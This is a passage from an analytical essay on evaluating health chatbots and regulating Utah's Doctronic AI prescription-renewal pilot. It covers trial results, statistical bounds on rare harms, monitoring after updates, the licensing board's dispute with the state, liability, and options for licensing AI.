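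A Chinese trial showed the clearest benefit. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,069 hospital patients to see a specialist with or without first using PreA, a chatbot that takes a history and writes a report for the specialist. Patients who used it alone had consultations averaging 3.14 minutes instead of 4.41, and they rated communication at 3.99 out of 5 instead of 3.44. Specialists rated the reports' help with coordinating care at 3.69, compared with 1.73 for the control reports, but the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex, so PreA's were almost certain to score higher. The shorter consultations are stronger evidence of a benefit, but the trial didn't measure whether patients became healthier or whether specialists missed anything in the shorter time.

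This reflects a difficulty with all such trials. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) notes that researchers have to balance outcomes they can clearly attribute to the model against more clinically meaningful ones, such as deaths, which have many other causes. PreA's trial measured the length of a consultation, which a chatbot can change directly. The Kenyan trial measured an outcome patients care about more and found a much smaller effect.

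### How much a clean review can rule out

Even a trial with thousands of patients says little about rare harms, and a panel of physicians reading answers has the same problem. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in a fraction p of cases. If the cases are independent, the chance that n of them contain no dangerous advice is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

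(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 250 cases, the review threshold in Utah's prescription pilot, the bound is about 1.2%. This assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only a fraction d, the bound becomes roughly 3/(n × d), so it doubles when they catch half:

| Reviewed cases with no errors found | Upper bound if reviewers catch every error | Upper bound if they catch half |
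|---|---|---|
| 26 | 10.9% | 21.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% |

To show with 95% confidence that a model gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, a developer needs about 30,000 cases in which perfect reviewers find no dangerous advice, or 60,000 if reviewers catch only half of it. Even half may be optimistic, since primary care physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts in one experiment. A model that passes 250 cases may have no dangerous faults, but it could also endanger 1 patient in 100 and still pass.

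The first row of the table comes from *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026). Some leading models made no severe under-triage errors, but the test set contained only 26 emergencies. The paper rightly calls the result an encouraging signal, not a guarantee.

A random sample has the same weakness on a larger scale. If 2% of questions describe an emergency, 250 random questions will include about five, and five error-free answers leave an upper bound of 45% for the error rate in emergencies. The developer can get a much tighter bound by collecting emergencies on purpose. If under-triage of emergencies is the only danger, a limit of 1 error in 10,000 across all questions allows 1 error in 200 emergencies, which the developer can demonstrate with about 600 error-free emergency cases instead of 30,000 random ones. The cases have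 to differ, because 16 versions of one asthma attack mostly test the same weakness. This method also can't find dangers that nobody thought to collect, such as a model suggesting a harmful substitute for table salt.

Trials have the same sample-size problem. According to Agweyu and colleagues, simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Evidence about most rare harms can only come from use after release.

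### Updates and monitoring

Thirty thousand clean cases are evidence about the model version that produced them, not necessarily about later ones. The Kenyan trial tested a May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and its researchers call the result a benchmark for that time because newer models will perform differently. Changing the instructions can matter as much as changing the model. On patient-style vignettes, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 86.7% when it only had to choose a letter and 90.0% when Fraile Navarro and colleagues added a long instruction to reason like a frontline clinician. With the same change, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 81.7% to 66.7%. Each model had only one run with the new instruction, but a 15-point drop is large enough that developers should not assume a prompt meant to improve performance is safe.

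After each update, a developer can limit the re-evaluation by running the old and new versions on the same stored cases and having physicians read the ones where the advice differs. For the man with the tight chest, they would look at any change from "today" to "this week". This comparison can find changes in the text of an answer. If the new version asks different questions or writes longer replies, the developer also needs to watch people use it, because users may leave out or misunderstand different things.

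After release, someone has to find out what happened to the patients. In the Kenyan trial, research assistants telephoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit, and an independent board could recommend stopping the trial. Consumer chatbots usually have no such follow-up or oversight. The developer can read the man's question and the model's reply, but if he never writes again, it won't know whether he is well, in hospital or dead. People the model sends to a doctor will at least be examined, so under-triage is most likely to go unnoticed among those it tells to wait. A developer with a limited budget for follow-up should give those users priority when asking for permission to contact people.

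Monitoring must also be able to change what the model does. Sariyar calls this interruptibility, meaning whether a revised judgement changes how people use the output. If follow-up shows that several people with chest tightness had heart attacks after the model told them to wait, someone needs the power to stop that advice the same day. A hospital could still use the same model to draft its doctors' notes.

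## Who grants permission: the Utah prescription pilot and proposals to license AI

In January 2026, a Utah state office allowed Doctronic, a company that offers a health chatbot and video visits with doctors, to begin renewing patients' prescriptions with AI. The office can stop the AI renewals at any time and for any reason. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the program as the first state-approved one in the country that lets AI legally take part in renewal decisions. By April, most members of Utah's medical licensing board wanted the state to suspend the program, partly because nobody had consulted them.

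### What the state allowed

Utah normally reserves prescription renewals for licensed practitioners. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax a state rule for one company if the agency that enforces the rule also signs the agreement. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing, which oversees doctors' licences. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms and, despite its title, is the text the parties signed in October 2025. The agreement ran for 12 months.

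Suppose the man with the tight chest lives in Utah and is running out of amlodipine, a blood pressure drug on Doctronic's list of about 190 medicines. He proves his identity and photographs the bottle. The system checks his prescription against Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and symptoms. If it finds a renewal appropriate, it approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply. If he mentions the tightness in his chest, it should pass the request to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

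The agreement reduced the physicians' role in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, whereas the signed agreement covers the first 250 patients in all. They differ because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy later changed the rule, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each group of medicines now moves to Phase 2 separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval.

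The new rule is much stricter. Under the old one, 250 patients who mostly took blood pressure tablets could have ended advance review for antidepressants too. Doctronic's list has at least nine classes of medicine, and if those are the groups, Phase 1 would cover at least 2,250 prescriptions. Reviews of a common drug could still end advance review for a rarely prescribed one in the same group, since the cardiovascular class includes both amlodipine and nitroglycerin, a treatment for angina. Even if 250 reviews in a group found no dangerous errors, the true rate could still be about 1.2%.

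The agreement also set no pass mark for any of the measures it named for Phase 1, such as how often physicians agreed with the AI. The office's later guidance describes a numeric agreement rate as the usual condition for moving to lighter review. A developer and a regulator should set that number before they see the results, because afterwards both may be tempted to accept whatever rate the system achieved.

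Phase 2 has a similar gap, because the agreement set no deadline for the physicians' reviews. If a physician spots a mistake within hours, she can call the man before he takes many tablets, but if she spots it after two months, he may have nearly finished a 90-day supply.

### The first five months

The state published its first results in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a physician, for example because the patient needed new laboratory tests. Converted to 100 requests, the physicians' verdicts look like this:

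| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | about 66 | about 6 (wanted more information) |
| AI referred the case to a physician | about 19 | about 9 (thought the AI too cautious) |

Physicians therefore agreed with the system in about 85% of all cases, and in 91% of those where it recommended renewal. A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

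The 97% is weaker evidence than it seems because only renewals that the first physicians objected to received a second review. That review could raise the figure above 91% but not lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the approved renewals and independently objected to 9% of them, both physicians would have approved only 83% of the AI's recommendations. The second physicians accepted about two-thirds of the disputed renewals. They should have accepted about 91% if the first physicians' objections had been random, so the objections probably identified renewals that were weaker.

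In *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, the AI office reported that clinicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with one another. As with automated judges, the less often clinicians agree with one another, the less reassuring this result is.

A larger problem is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the man didn't think to mention his chest and the system didn't ask the right question, the physician would read an unremarkable history and approve, and the pilot would record this as agreement. To detect such mistakes, a physician would have to interview a random sample of patients herself, before seeing the AI's notes. It would also help to use a physician from outside Doctronic, since the reviewers in these results worked for the company. The state has begun an independent evaluation.

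After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as ranging from none to "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team had found weaknesses by attacking the system, but the office judged that its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot helped patients. The lack of incidents during Phase 1 is also partly due to the physicians, who could stop a bad renewal before it reached the pharmacy.

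Seven months after the launch, Doctronic was still in Phase 1. The agreement requires physicians to review every decision in Phase 2, although Fierce Healthcare describes that phase as a check on 10% of cases. The first term ended in October 2026, and any extension requires a new decision by the office.

Utah has gone further with other companies. It has authorised Nolla Health's AI to diagnose mild acne and start treatment with creams from an approved list, not just continue existing treatment. *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (Utah News Dispatch, 2026) reports contracts with two of the state's health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, among others. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that in October the state added three pilots that could eventually provide care plans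 and medicines without human review.

### The board's demand and the state's refusal

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic program. The board argued in its letter that at every renewal a clinician must consider whether the dose is still right, whether side effects or interactions have appeared, and whether the drug still works. Patients who renew without this assessment may stay on outdated treatment for years.

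The board also objected that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. The letter dates the agreement to 6 January, the day of the announcement, but the parties had signed it more than ten weeks earlier. This strengthens the complaint, because the state had time to consult the board before any patient used the system.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the directors of the division and the AI office said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician still approved every renewal. They denied the letter's suggestion of financial motives. They also pointed out that the board's role is advisory, and objected that the 11 of its 14 members who signed the letter had acted outside a public meeting. They invited the board to review the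 pilot's data and comment on future proposals.

The state was partly talking about checks on individual prescriptions, while the board was talking about how the program was run. The physician who checks the man's renewal can read his answers and refuse the renewal, but she can't decide that 250 prescriptions are too few, that a blood thinner should come off the list, or that Doctronic's own doctors shouldn't do the checking. The board wanted a say in those decisions. The state refused to suspend the pilot mainly because physicians were checking every case. That was a good reason not to suspend Phase 1, but it didn't answer the complaint that the board had had no say in a plan to remove those checks.

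The board demanded suspension of the pilot without presenting an example of a dangerous renewal. Its members had more success when they objected to particular drugs. Members of the medical and pharmacy boards publicly raised concerns about several, including blood thinners, steroids, diuretics and medicines for irregular heartbeat. In May the AI office proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and tightening the rules for several others. Flecainide has since come off the list, along with butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets.

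The board has also set up a working group that meets with the AI office. New clinical proposals now go to this group before approval, but the board still can't veto them.

### What waiting costs patients

The strongest official case for the pilot is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which considers whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's full medical record. It cites estimates that missed medication is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, and that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. New patients in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment, and if the man runs out of amlodipine while he waits, his blood pressure will probably rise.

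The memo also argues that critics compare the AI with a standard of care that many patients don't get. A covering doctor may approve a queue of renewals with little individual review. Telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients they have never met. A Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled medicine, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorisation.

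This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks each renewal now involves a careful consultation. But the memo concedes that a pharmacist may know the patient and can see them, while the AI exchanges text with a stranger. It also concedes that recent test results and other changes matter most in chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's patients have.

The office decided not to require access to patients' full records. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth visit, and note why any patient declined. One reason was that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list did not remove the need for records as completely as the office assumed. The same memo proposes that patients on certain blood thinners, or on the diuretic chlorthalidone, have recent laboratory results on file. It also names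 kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on Doctronic's original list.

The figure of 125,000 deaths also needs careful interpretation. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription, counting patients who can't afford the drug. If the same share applied to deaths, it would account for 37,500 a year nationally. Utah has about 1% of the country's population, so its share would be around 375, and faster renewals could prevent only some of those. This estimate is rough, but it's large enough that nobody should assume suspension is the safe choice.

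However, suspending the pilot and delaying Phase 2 have very different effects. Suspension would have closed a route to medicine for people who were already using it. If Phase 1 continues, the man still gets his tablets after a physician reviews his request. The delay takes up her time and some of his, and it limits how many people the service can handle. The benefits of access are therefore a much stronger reason to keep the pilot open than to remove the physicians.

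### The physicians' objection to agreement rates

In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, wrote to the board to support a cautious approach. The college argued that agreement between the AI and its reviewers doesn't by itself show that the system is safe without the reviewers. It wanted independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the system misses important problems, wrongly approves or refuses renewals, or serves some groups of patients worse than others. It urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until that evidence exists.

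The college is right about agreement rates, for the same reasons that apply to Doctronic's own figures. But its warning about automation bias also weakens its case for keeping physicians in place. If physicians trust the AI's recommendations too readily, the 91% figure overstates how good those recommendations are, and the physicians protect patients less than the college hopes.

A stricter Phase 1 could provide much of the missing evidence without exposing anyone to unsupervised renewals. The AI and a physician would each decide on the same request without seeing the other's decision, and only the physician's would take effect. An outside panel would examine the cases where they differed and a random sample of those where they agreed. This would still provide little evidence about rare harms, but it would be far more informative than asking physicians whether they accept what the AI has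 already recommended.

Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), from a consumer advocacy group, disputes that renewals are a low-risk place to start. Doctronic's application had described routine renewals as lower-risk encounters that could receive less regulatory scrutiny. The risk varies from one renewal to another. A third year of allergy tablets is nearly administrative, but blood pressure tablets for a man with new chest tightness are a higher-risk request. The system has to distinguish between such requests before it can treat any of them as routine.

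### Whose name is on the prescription

Utah's AI office says that a licensed physician's name appears on every renewal and that physicians' licensing standards are "untouched". The October agreement doesn't support the second claim. In it, the licensing division promised not to enforce certain rules, including those on unprofessional conduct, against a Doctronic clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI. The promise covers clinicians who have no direct contact with the patient. In Phase 3, the physician named on the man's prescription might never have seen his request, and the state could not discipline her for that alone.

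Patients can still sue, and the agreement waives none of their legal remedies. But the AI office's May memo found that Doctronic's terms of service included a clause stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. Its current guidance bars companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires them to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure themselves.

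Whether a patient would win a lawsuit is unclear. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello explains that courts have not decided whether the company behind the AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, mostly because nobody has brought the question to them. Doctronic says that it has an AI malpractice policy. Insurance makes a successful claimant more likely to be paid, but it doesn't settle whom a patient should sue or what the patient has to prove.

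Utah stresses that its agreement is not an endorsement or approval of the product. This is a sensible legal precaution, but it means that nobody formally declares the system ready, even though officials decided that the AI could be used on patients and physicians decide on individual renewals.

### Other candidates for the decision

Utah's arrangement is one of several possible ways to allocate the decision. Four of them compare as follows:

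| Who judges | On what evidence | By what standard | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state AI office and licensing agency, as in Utah | Company reports, clinicians' reviews and state audits | Safe enough to test in one role for a limited time | The company and perhaps the named physician, but courts have yet to settle it |
| A medical board | For doctors, training, examinations and complaints; for AI, boards would need new tests | Fitness to practise | The licence holder |
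| The treating physician | The patient's case and what is known about the tool | The standard of care | Mainly the physician |
| A device regulator such as the FDA | Studies and technical data from the maker | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, or substantial equivalence to a device already on the market | Mainly the maker |

Medical boards know how practice goes wrong and have no product to sell. Even Utah's AI office describes its board as well placed to notice where a pilot's oversight is weak. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents these boards nationally, issued AI guidance in 2024 under which physicians remain responsible when they use these tools. In its application, Doctronic cited the guidance's call for collaboration between physicians, regulators and innovators. But boards mainly license and discipline individuals, so they would need statisticians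 and software engineers to judge a system that can repeat one mistake across thousands of patients. Their members may also have an interest in protecting their profession's work.

The American Medical Association holds that an AI system cannot be licensed as a physician. The best argument for this is that a licence makes a doctor accountable as well as certifying her skill. She owes duties to her patient, has to explain herself if something goes wrong, and can lose her livelihood. A model has no livelihood, and a company that lost permission for one model could apply again with another.

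But states already license hospitals and pharmacies, which aren't people either. Patients are protected when somebody can withdraw permission and make the responsible party pay for harm, and a law could apply both to the developer. Reserving the licence for humans also achieves little if a physician signs thousands of renewals that she never reads. Anyone who wants to keep human judgement in the process has to specify what the human must do.

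The Cicero Institute, a policy group in Texas, would go much further towards licensing AI. Its model bill for state legislatures would grant a licence by default after 90 days. Such a deadline is attractive because officials, like clinicians, have a reason to be too cautious. Under the default, they could not block an application by doing nothing, and would have to examine it and find a reason to refuse it.

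Utah's experience suggests that 90 days is too short. When Doctronic's system had been live for about that long, the AI office reported that it needed more time to draw firm conclusions. The deadline would be more reasonable if companies gathered their evidence before applying, but the regulator would still have to check that evidence. Utah's office told the medical board that it had about 40 new proposals to evaluate. If they had all arrived together under a 90-day limit, the office would have had to finish one roughly every two days, and any it didn't reach would have gone ahead unexamined. A legislature could keep pressure on officials without granting licences by default if it required a reasoned decision by a fixed date and allowed an appeal to a court when officials missed it.

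A default licence also does not settle the standard of evidence or the liability for harm. A bill would have to specify both. At the least, a company licensed only because a deadline passed should not be able to present the licence in court as a finding that its product was safe.

The FDA could evaluate a system once for the whole country, with specialist staff and the power to demand data that a state office might struggle to get. This would spare developers 50 different standards and stop them from choosing the most lenient state. The usual objections are that federal review would cause delay and that the FDA is a poor fit, because it regulates medical products while states regulate medical practice, and software that renews prescriptions on its own falls under both. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI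 to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Utah can waive only its own rules, so the pilot depends on the FDA's restraint, which isn't evidence that the agency has examined Doctronic's system and found it safe.

One long-term option Utah is considering, described in its slides for the medical board, would combine federal and state oversight in a process based on how doctors qualify. The FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would enforce the rules afterwards. According to TechTarget's summary, the physician Eric Bressman also favours a licensing framework, arguing that common standards protected patients from unevenly trained doctors.

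The comparison with a residency fails when the software changes, because a doctor remains recognisably the same after she finishes her training. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians found some of its referrals too cautious. That might help many patients, but the reviews from Phase 1 would then describe a more cautious system than the one in use. Mello warns of a related problem, "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the original received. A licence for AI would therefore have to name the version and the task it covers. If a change makes the system readier to approve the man's tablets, a physician should again check each renewal first.
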